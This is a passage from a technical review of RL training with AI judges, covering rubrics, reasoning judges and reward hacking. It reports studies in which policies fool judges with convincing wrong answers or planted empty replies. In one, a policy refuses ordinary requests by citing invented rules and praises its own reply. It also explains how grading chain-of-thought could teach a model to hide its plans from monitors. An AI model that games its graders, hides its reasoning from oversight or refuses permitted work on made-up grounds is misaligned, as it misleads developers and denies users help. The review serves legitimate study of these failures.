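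The third difference is the scale of the reward. Direct scores run from −1 to 1, while a reward model's scores can have any spread. With the same $\beta$, a wider spread lets the policy move further from its starting point, so one policy may have trained under a looser constraint than the other.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train four policies with the same labeler and the same spread of rewards on the starting policy's answers:

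| Source of the reward | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the labeler's comparisons | Reproduces the ordinary method |
| Reward model trained on the labeler's grades of the same answers | Any change from the first run comes from grading instead of comparing |
| The same, but periodically retrained on grades of the current policy's answers | Any gain over the second run comes from fresh data |
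| The labeler's grades themselves | Any remaining gain comes from avoiding imitation |

The two graded reward models should be trained on the same total number of labels, or the retrained one might perform better only because it had more data. Lee and colleagues mention periodic retraining as a known remedy for staleness, but did not test it because it takes a lot of time.

Researchers could also check this without any new training, by saving the policy at several points and having the labeler and the reward model score the same answers from each. If the scores already differ at the first point, the reward model is a poor imitation of the labeler. If they match at first and diverge later, the reward model has become stale as the policy changed.

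### One call per answer, or one round of labels

With direct scoring, the labeler has to score every answer the policy writes during training. In Lee and colleagues' setup, ordinary RLAIF takes about 184,000 labeler passes, two for each of 92,000 pairs. Reinforcement learning then goes through about 117,000 posts eight times. If the policy writes one summary per post each time, direct scoring would require the labeler to score about 935,000 answers.

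Ordinary RLAIF also has to score all those answers, but with the reward model. Let the labeler cost $k$ times as much per pass as the reward model. Leaving out the cost of rationales and of training the reward model, the totals in thousands of reward model passes are

$$\text{direct}=935k,\qquad \text{ordinary}=184k+935$$

The two methods take equal compute at a $k$ of about 1.25. When the labeler is the same size as the reward model, as in the direct summarization run, direct scoring takes slightly less compute. When the labeler takes 20 times as much compute as the reward model, direct scoring takes about four times as much as the other method. This explains why Lee and colleagues used their smallest labeler for direct scoring, although they had enough compute to label pairs once with their largest.

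A developer who can afford the calls can change what a direct labeler rewards by changing its prompt, whereas a reward model needs new labels and retraining. When Guo and colleagues prompted their labeler to prefer shorter answers, the average length of the policy's answers fell by about two-thirds, and their quality was still better than the SFT baseline's.

### Fresh comparisons

Guo and colleagues also removed the reward model, but their labeler compares answers instead of grading them. At each step of their method, online AI feedback, the labeler compares two new answers from the policy, as in Raychev and colleagues' online DPO. Ordinary DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of pairs, usually written by other models.

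The policy was PaLM 2 XS and the labeler was PaLM 2 L, which again judged each pair in both orders. On summarization, human raters preferred the online policy to an offline DPO policy 64% of the time and the offline one 8%, with 29% ties. They also preferred the online policy on helpfulness (59% to 20%) and harmlessness (60% to 4%). The summarization result was similar for two alternatives to DPO.

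The training curves fit the idea that old data goes stale. With Gemini Pro as the judge, the offline policy's win rate over SFT dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps. The online policy's win rate kept rising and passed the offline policy's after 4,000 steps.

However, the offline policy was trained on human preferences and the online policy on PaLM 2 L's labels, so the runs differ in the labeler as well as in when the answers were labeled. Training the offline policy on PaLM 2 L's labels for the old pairs would isolate the effect of fresh answers.

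Guo and colleagues also had raters choose among summaries from four policies. The raters preferred online DPO's summary 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%, with ties in the other 26%. Online DPO's lead is much larger than the lead direct RLAIF had over ordinary RLAIF, but it can't all be attributed to the lack of a reward model, because online DPO also uses a different training algorithm.

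### Scoring against a rubric

A single grade leaves the labeler to decide what makes an answer good. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the judge a list of criteria for each question. They test two ways of turning the list into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

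$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. If the only criterion is "the final answer is correct", this is the reward used for mathematics and code. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole list of criteria and gives one grade from 1 to 10, so this version is much like direct RLAIF with a more detailed prompt.

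One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The table shows how two invented answers score under the weights they used in training. Answer A does the calculation well but recommends the full 780, while answer B recommends 150 and explains why, without showing the calculation.

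| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the arithmetic | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the danger of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
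| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 2.7/5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

The dangerous answer earns slightly more than the safe one. A stricter judge might give answer A only 0.38, denying it credit for the arithmetic because the full criterion also mentions adjusting the dose. But the example shows that when separate criteria are added up, enough minor successes can outweigh a fatal mistake. A judge giving one overall grade can mark the answer down for the dose alone.

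Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results with the implicit version, and they call fixed weights brittle. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with a judge that graded answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, implicit rubric scoring produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond.

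GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench results, so that gain may partly reflect its preferences. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because that benchmark has an answer key.

A second experiment, trained and tested on separate parts of HealthBench, gives a better idea of where the improvement comes from:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
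| Grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Grade from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer adds 7.8 points to the simple grade, about two-thirds of the 12-point gain from the best rubric. The weakest rubric method beats grading against a reference by 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts, a difference too small to show which is better, though Gunjal and colleagues claim a clear advantage for the rubric. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving the judge information about the right answer, whether as a reference or a rubric. The reference answers also helped far more as a source of rubrics than as examples to imitate.

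Some details of the rubric mattered little. Removing the labels that mark criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about common mistakes left it at 37.2%. A policy trained with rubrics that Qwen 7B wrote without reference answers scored 31.9%, close to the 32.4% with rubrics from OpenAI's o3-mini. Using the same generic criteria for every question, such as "the response is concise", worked poorly because they missed what each question required.

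Rubrics also reduce the compute needed for direct scoring by allowing a smaller judge. Policies trained with judges of different sizes scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics, and between 0.220 and 0.254 without. The smallest judge gained the most. But explicit scoring, which checks each criterion separately, takes 120 judgments per prompt at the setup's averages of 16 answers per prompt and 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 16 for implicit scoring.

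A rubric can stop working as the policy improves, much like a stale reward model. Once every answer in a group meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to each reward and provides no training signal. A criterion that a share $p$ of answers meet contributes variance proportional to $p(1-p)$, so one that 95% of answers meet contributes about a fifth as much as one that half meet.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) addresses this problem for agents by revising the rubric as the agent's supporting software changes. A model reads reports of successful and failed runs, along with a list of failures that no criterion caught. It then proposes criteria that should distinguish successes from failures, and can replace criteria that gave nearly every run the same verdict. The method still needs someone to label the runs as successes or failures without relying on the rubric.

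Developers can combine rubrics with exact checks when only some answers can be checked exactly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study that used exact checks for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The study found that combining them worked better than using either reward alone.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving a verdict or score, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs a number with no explanation. The judge may be an off-the-shelf model prompted for the task, or developers may train one. Raychev and colleagues, for example, trained their thinking judges by rewarding them for correct verdicts.

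Reasoning gives the judge a chance to check a calculation or compare a claim with the source before committing itself. But it weakens the trick that gives direct RLAIF its fractional scores. Let $z$ be the rationale. The score now depends on which rationale the judge happens to write, and the quantity one would like is the average over all of them:

$$s(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y,z)\Big]$$

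Suppose the judge notices an error in half of its rationales and then gives a 3, but misses it in the rest and gives an 8. The average is 5.5, but any single call returns a 3 or an 8. Reading the token probabilities recovers little of the judge's uncertainty, because nearly all the probability is likely to fall on one grade once the rationale has reached a verdict. Sampling several rationales would recover more of it, but each one takes more compute. Yuan and colleagues averaged three judgments per answer in their self-rewarding experiments.

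*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) illustrates how much computation this scoring can take with recent models. The policy, Claude Haiku 4.5, learns to write experiment plans for alignment research. The expert judge, Claude Opus 4.5, writes a detailed report before it gives a score, and can use up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. If it used all of them each time, scoring the 935,000 summaries in the earlier calculation would take about 30 billion tokens of reasoning.

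The study treats training directly on the expert's scores as the best one could hope for in performance, but calls it "not practically tractable". A cheaper alternative is to use Haiku 4.5 itself as the judge, with the same grading prompt. The proposed method is a compromise in which the expert judges a limited number of answers during training, and its written comments help the cheaper judge grade the rest. Because the comments concern the policy's recent answers, they also help keep the judging from becoming outdated, as periodically retraining a reward model would.

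### What developers report

Some developers now use model-assigned scores alongside exact checks. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a reinforcement learning system that combines verifiable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model learns from evaluating its own outputs. This production system uses the idea that Lee and colleagues tested with one small model, but adds a rubric and a second source of reward.

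Kimi's announcement gives mathematics and competitive programming as examples of tasks with verifiable rewards, and writing a research report as an example of a task without them. It also describes using a judge to select training data. Simulated agents attempt tasks with tools, a language model checks the results against each task's rubric, and the successful runs become training data. A mistake by the judge lets a bad example into the data, but the policy isn't changing its behavior in response to the judge during selection.

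We can't tell from the July 2025 report how much of the model's performance came from the self-assigned rewards. Finding out would require training the same model with and without them, which is expensive at that scale.

OpenAI also uses model graders. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes them as language models that read transcripts and produce scores used in the reward. The review concerns a mistake that let those graders read the chain of thought.

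### What the grader reads

The graders described so far mostly read a question, an answer and some instructions. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, also gives the grader one criterion at a time and tells it to judge only that criterion and not to reward generic background material. This stops a polished introduction from raising the score when a required fact is missing.

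Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that its automated graders do not have access to this reasoning during reinforcement learning. Without it, the graders might miss errors that they would otherwise catch.

OpenAI's reason is that it monitors the chain of thought for signs of misbehavior, and rewarding or punishing its contents could make it less informative. Suppose a policy writes that it will flatter the user because flattery scores well, and then does so. Penalizing the stated plan may teach the policy to stop flattering, or it may teach the policy to flatter without mentioning the plan, which earns the same reward and leaves no sign of the plan for the monitor to detect.

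OpenAI's graders accidentally had access to the chain of thought during the training of some recent models. After investigating, OpenAI was less worried about those particular incidents, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI still aims to keep the reasoning away from graders because it expects that enough grading pressure on the reasoning would eventually make monitoring less reliable. To help track this, it has published tests of how well a monitor can learn what a model is doing from its chain of thought.

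Hiding the chain of thought reduces the pressure on it but may not eliminate that pressure, since the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Hiding it also conflicts with using rubrics to penalize unsound steps in mathematical reasoning even when the final answer is correct, a use that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes. A developer can partly avoid this conflict by asking for the working in the answer, as Gunjal and colleagues' bicarbonate rubric does, and grading only the answer.

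## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a judge

A judge's error rate depends on the answers it reads, and training changes those answers. The policy learns to write more of whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers. An error rate measured before training can therefore be far too low by the end, even if the judge never changes.

Suppose that on a hard question, 1% of a policy's answers are right, 1% are wrong but convincing, and 98% are plainly wrong. The judge accepts only the right answers and the convincing ones, so its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 1 in 99. Once training has removed everything the judge rejects, accuracy has risen from 1% to 50%, but the judge accepts every wrong answer that is left. This rise in accuracy helps explain why training against a flawed judge can work for a while. But if the judge scores convincing wrong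 answers at 1.0 and right ones at 0.9, training with the KL weight of 0.05 that Lee and colleagues used leaves only about 12% of the final answers right.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the judge's bias toward features such as length or flattery, and $\epsilon$ is noise. A policy hacks the reward when it learns to raise $B$ while $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls.

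Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the classic measurements for trained reward models in 2022. According to *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), they found that training a policy against such a model first raises the true reward and then lowers it. The shape of the curve changed smoothly with the reward model's size, and larger reward models were more robust. Later studies of language models as judges found that the early improvement is sometimes missing.

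### Which errors the policy finds

A policy can exploit a judge's error only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\,\hat p\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat p$ is how often the starting policy writes a certain kind of bad answer, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy writes only 0.5% of the time earns about 1.2. The policy should find the first pattern sooner, although the judge is more vulnerable to the other.

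Lyu and colleagues tested this on math problems, with judges that compare the policy's answer with a reference answer. On ordinary answers, the six judges they measured had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 93% to 99%. But several of them accepted certain replies with no mathematical content on more than 60% of problems. An ordinary accuracy test misses this failure because policies almost never write such replies. The starting policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, wrote one in 19 of 174,760 attempts.

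The team therefore planted 14 patterns of this kind by fine-tuning the policy on small amounts of each, then trained it with GRPO. In the 12 main runs where the policy came to exploit a pattern, the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs. Runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps, so the experiment is better evidence about which flaw a policy exploits than about how often exploitation happens naturally.

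The policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in one run of three. The more accurate judge happened to accept the planted patterns more often.

Exploitation occurred only on problems that the policy seldom solved. In a GRPO group of eight where a share $q$ of the answers earn the reward, each rewarded answer has an advantage of

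$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If only one answer in a group of eight earns the reward, its advantage is 2.5, compared with 0.35 for each rewarded answer if seven do. On a hard problem, an empty reply that the judge accepts may be the only rewarded answer in its group, in which case training reinforces it strongly.

In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one of the patterns, as a developer might after discovering it. The policy found another pattern in all four. This fits Karpathy's remark that a judge patched against one adversarial example will still have others, though the researchers had planted all of these patterns themselves.

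### Acceptance without accuracy

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies a subtler error, wrong answers that look like proper solutions. The policies are Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the questions come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In each round, the model writes four answers to each of 128 questions and judges them itself, without a reference answer. DPO then trains it to prefer the answers it accepted over those it rejected.

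Most runs suppress the model's reasoning by turning off its thinking mode and asking for a short structured answer. This deliberately keeps the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy near 20%, so there are many wrong answers that the judge could mistake for right ones.

Zhou checks each final answer against the known solution. The judge never sees this check, and training never uses it. On all 1,319 test questions, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8% after two rounds, averaged over three runs, while the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

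The difference between acceptance and accuracy follows directly from the judge's two error rates. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $n$ its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. The judge accepts a share $1-n$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, so its acceptance rate is

$$p=a(1-n)+(1-a)f$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

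$$p-a=(1-a)f-an$$

Before training, accuracy was 0.209, and the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and 96.4% of right ones. The formula gives

$$0.791\times0.651-0.209\times0.036=0.515-0.008=0.507$$

which matches the measured difference, 0.716 − 0.209. So about two-thirds of the final gap of 0.735 was there before training began. This judge was bad to start with, and training made it worse by another 23 points.

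Training made the model's wrong answers more convincing to the judge. The model in training was also the judge, so it could have just become more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the original, frozen judge score answers to a subset of 128 questions, written before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. The wrong answers after training were shorter on average and well formed, with their mistakes in the arithmetic, so a filter for strange or padded text would not have caught them.

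A control run used the exact-match check as the reward instead of the judge's verdict and kept the rest of the training the same. The gap moved by less than one point, which is good evidence that the judge's reward caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only 3 points, because two short rounds on 128 questions improve the model little even with a perfect reward. The judge's reward is therefore not the only reason accuracy stayed flat in the main experiment.

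### When the gap is small

Since a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers, the gap cannot exceed $1-a$. This bound is true by definition at any given moment, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Experiments can measure how close training comes to it. In the suppressed format, the gap reached 0.735, against a limit of 0.791.

When Zhou let the 4-billion-parameter model reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model started at 89%, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct. The danger is therefore greatest on questions the policy can barely answer or can't answer, which are also the ones where a developer most wants it to improve.

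A judge can be unreliable even when the gap is small. In the run with 84% starting accuracy, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers.

The inflation does not happen every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. The study is a single-author preprint that used small models and mostly one set of easy math problems, and several of its figures come from the 128-question subset. Wang later found the same general pattern using separate judges and a different training algorithm.

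### Other judges accept the same errors

If the policy had learned to exploit one model's quirks, other models should not give its answers the same inflated scores. Zhou had several judges score the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers before and after training. Only one of them, the policy's own judge, had been used in that training. The figures come from a single run, the one with the mildest inflation.

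| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Right minus wrong accepted, before | Right minus wrong accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% | 31 points | 6 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% | 36 points | 10 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 38 points | 17 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 21 points | 5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 27 points | 8 points |
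| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44% | 55% | 31 points | 9 points |

The last two columns show how much more likely a judge is to accept a right answer than a wrong one. After training, most judges accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones. Llama's false-positive rate rose the least, but Llama also rejected more right answers than before.

Requiring judges from three model families to agree barely helped, mostly because training against one judge had raised all three judges' error rates. Individually, the judges accepted 90.6%, 56.8% and 91.8% of the wrong answers, so the panel would have accepted 47% of them even if the judges' errors had been independent. It actually accepted 55%, and shared errors on individual answers account for the 8-point difference. Zhou's explanation, that judges without a reference answer all respond to how plausible an answer looks and so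 make the same mistakes, is therefore only partly right.

Using the panel's joint verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. It also raised the share accepted by a Qwen3 14B judge that had no part in the reward, from 56% to 85%. Earlier results for ensembles of reward models were somewhat more favorable. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) summarizes them as showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, partly because their members share errors.

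### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to have the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. When the judge was only told to recompute the problem and reject when unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers after training. When it had to write down its own answer first, with the policy's answer still in view, it accepted 1.2% of them, or about one wrong answer on 128 questions.

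The mechanism is easy to follow. The judge accepts an answer only if it exactly matches the judge's own. If the judge works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

$$f\le 1-s$$

where $s$ is its accuracy at solving the problems. Qwen3 4B solved 93% of them, which caps its false-positive rate at 7%. The measured rate is lower still because two solvers who both go wrong usually arrive at different numbers. By the same reasoning, a judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers cannot be working independently, whatever its instructions tell it to do.

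Zhou attributes the improvement to the commitment alone. But the acceptance rule also changed, from a score the judge assigns to a mechanical comparison of two answers. Having the judge commit first and then assign a score freely would separate the two effects.

The setup is also slightly artificial. The same 4-billion-parameter model gets 21% right as the policy and 93% right as an independent solver, presumably because the solver can write out its working. A developer could let the policy do the same. The remedy would be most valuable where the policy is at least as good as the judge, but the limit of $1-s$ gives less protection there.

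On programming problems, committing to a solution before judging helped only the larger of two judges. In an experiment without training, Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each problem and choose one by its own judgment. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the share of chosen programs that passed the tests was 0.59. It rose to 0.64 when the judge first committed to its own solution, because its solutions were mostly wrong. When an 8-billion-parameter model judged the same programs, committing first cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23.

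Zhou tested only the stricter version as a training reward, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflation, but the policy's math accuracy stayed flat.

### The judge's strength and the policy's

Many developers would respond to these results by using a stronger judge. That might help because reward hacking depends on how good the judge is, or because it depends on how much better the judge is than the policy. The second possibility would be worse for scalable oversight, since people hope to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

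Wang tried to distinguish between the accounts by training two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges of several sizes and families. The judges were frozen and scored GSM8K solutions without a reference answer, and training used no KL penalty. Claude Opus 5.5 did the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. The table gives the results for the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy on held-out problems. AUC, measured before training, is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.

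| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

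Every judge's false-positive rate at least doubled. Within each family, the larger judge held up better, but size is a poor guide across families. Wang measures how far a judge has been worn down as the share of its initial room for error that training used up:

$$h=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_0}{1-\mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

For judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, $h$ settled at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

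Two of these runs also exceed the version of Zhou's limit that uses starting accuracy. For a policy that starts at 33% accuracy, the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy should stay below 0.67. Against the weakest Qwen judge, the acceptance rate on held-out answers reached almost 100% while accuracy fell to 9%, a gap of 0.91. With OLMo 2 1B, the gap was 0.98. This version of the limit assumes that training doesn't make the policy less accurate, but accuracy clearly fell in both runs.

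Some of the evidence suggests that the judge's own quality matters more than its lead over the policy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge has a bigger lead over the 0.5-billion-parameter policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge has over the 1.5-billion-parameter one, yet its $h$ reached 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner. Over all 12 combinations of policy and judge, a higher AUC went with a lower final $h$ (a rank correlation of −0.69), but Wang could not statistically separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of its lead.

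Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The most important case for scalable oversight, in which the policy is clearly more capable than its judge, is therefore almost untested here.

No combination raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points when the policy gave its most likely answer. To test whether the judges' rewards were limiting improvement, Wang trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' rewards had limited its improvement. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, but the interval includes zero, so its lack of progress may have had other causes.

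The training answers, which are random samples from the policy, became more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations, by as much as 25 points, so a developer who watched only those answers would have been more optimistic. In the four cases Wang checked, accuracy rose mostly because the policy gave more probability to answers it already favored.

### Reasoning judges and a deceived referee

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied general instruction-following, which, unlike GSM8K, has no answer key. Instead, they used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge. This judge labeled the data for training smaller judges and later graded the policies, much as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's design.

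The smaller judges were Qwen3 models that scored answers from 0 to 9. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first and had been trained partly to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Policies trained against judges without reasoning mostly reached those judges' top score of 9, but their scores from the gold-standard judge eventually collapsed. With a larger judge, the gold-standard score peaked higher and collapsed later. With the stronger reasoning judges, the gold-standard score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then fast.

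Judges that agreed more with the gold-standard judge did not always train better policies. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.9 on a 100-point measure of agreement, below the 87.8 of a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, yet the gold-standard judge rated its policies much higher. Another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which had not imitated the gold-standard judge's reasoning, scored 85.1, and its policies collapsed like the others.

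The researchers read the best policy's answers and found that it had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge. The Llama 3.1 8B policy declined ordinary requests, cited an invented rule as the reason, and then praised its own reply. It did so consistently in more than 100 examples. The judge's prompt already warned against answers designed to win a high score, and further changes to the prompt did not help.

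The small policy also deceived a much larger judge that had no part in its training. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, ranking it above several far stronger models. A variant trained with pairwise comparisons scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult technical prompts.

Reasoning judges train policies that get better grades from the gold-standard judge, but the policies got the best of those grades by deceiving it. It is therefore misleading to call these policies better without qualification. The small judges that imitated the gold-standard judge's reasoning may also have picked up its weaknesses, so the same outputs would fool both. This would explain why the imitation mattered so much, though the study doesn't test it. Raychev and colleagues found that judges without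 reasoning usually trained better policies for creative writing. Their grader was also a language model, so without human ratings, neither result settles which kind of judge is better.

### Stopping early and staying close to the start

If accuracy rises before it falls, a developer could stop training at the peak, but finding the peak requires a measure other than the judge's score. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a much more capable policy, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and a weaker frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When the policy was trained on competition-style math problems, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, so the reward curve did not show where the peak was.

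There may also be no point at which stopping keeps all the improvement and avoids the exploitation. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, $h$ passed 0.3 before the accuracy of the training answers peaked, so the policy was learning to fool the judge while its samples were still getting better. The average number of steps for $h$ to reach 0.3 ranged from 13 to 49 across the 12 combinations, so Karpathy's guess of 10 or 20 safe steps looks reasonable for weak judges. Liu and colleagues' policies took hundreds of steps to find their most effective trick, so a short test run might have missed it.

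A KL penalty with a large enough weight must prevent reward hacking, because at some point it stops the policy from learning at all. The evidence that a smaller weight can prevent hacking and still allow useful learning is weak. Liu and colleagues tried weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy hacked the judge at every setting. They note that Gao and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from the penalty. These weights are not directly comparable with the 0.05 that Lee and colleagues used, because the reward scales and algorithms differ.

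Wang's measurements suggest that no single distance is safe for every judge. When $h$ reached 0.3, the smaller policy, trained against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, had moved 5 to 7 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. The larger policy, trained against the 7-billion-parameter judge, had moved 13.5 to 16 nats. A limit of 10 nats would have stopped the smaller policy too late and the larger one too early.

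### Reference answers, audits and a critic

Checking responses against known answers is the best-supported protection. In Zhou's control, using exact matching as the reward avoided the inflation, and it gave Wang's larger policy its only clear gain. Having a language model compare responses with the reference answer is less safe, as Lyu and colleagues showed with planted patterns. But one of their judges, xVerify, a half-billion-parameter model built to compare answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

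When known answers exist for only a few questions, a developer can keep those questions out of training and use them to audit the policy. Such an audit would have exposed the failure in all of Zhou's inflated runs, and a few hundred questions are enough to detect a gap of 50 points. The audit doesn't fix the problem, though, and a developer who repeatedly adjusts the training to pass it will gradually make it part of the reward.

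Lyu and colleagues run their exposure audit before training begins. A developer can use it to find the flaw that most needs fixing, but only if someone has thought to list that flaw. The audit predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In several runs, a pattern with a higher false-positive rate later replaced the first one.

Kenton and colleagues offer a form of debate as a remedy that doesn't require known answers. After the policy writes a solution, a second copy of it writes a critique, and the judge reads both. The policy's reward is the share of the judge's votes it wins, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with exact answers as the reward, and it stayed near its peak for much longer than without a critic. Slower training could explain some of that stability, since the debate runs used a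 quarter of the learning rate and gave half of each batch to the critic.

The critic can also fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but made complicated objections harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players.

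### Tasks without a checkable answer

Most of these protections depend on a final answer that someone can check or match. Essays, advice and summaries have none, and two good essays on the same topic will differ, so a judge can't simply compare the policy's essay with its own. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric before reading the answer.

Liu and colleagues ran something close to that test. The gold-standard judge wrote a rubric for each request without seeing any answer, and a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning used the rubric to score the policy's answers. The rubrics raised the smaller judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policy still hacked the smaller judge. A judge that reasons through each criterion might do better.

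A second judge from another developer is a weak check on open-ended work, because the deceptive policy did so well with GPT-4.1. A developer could also try the same judge and training method on math problems first, to see how soon the judge fails. Kenton and colleagues use math as a stand-in this way, but nobody has shown that a judge that lasts 500 steps on math will last as long on medical advice.

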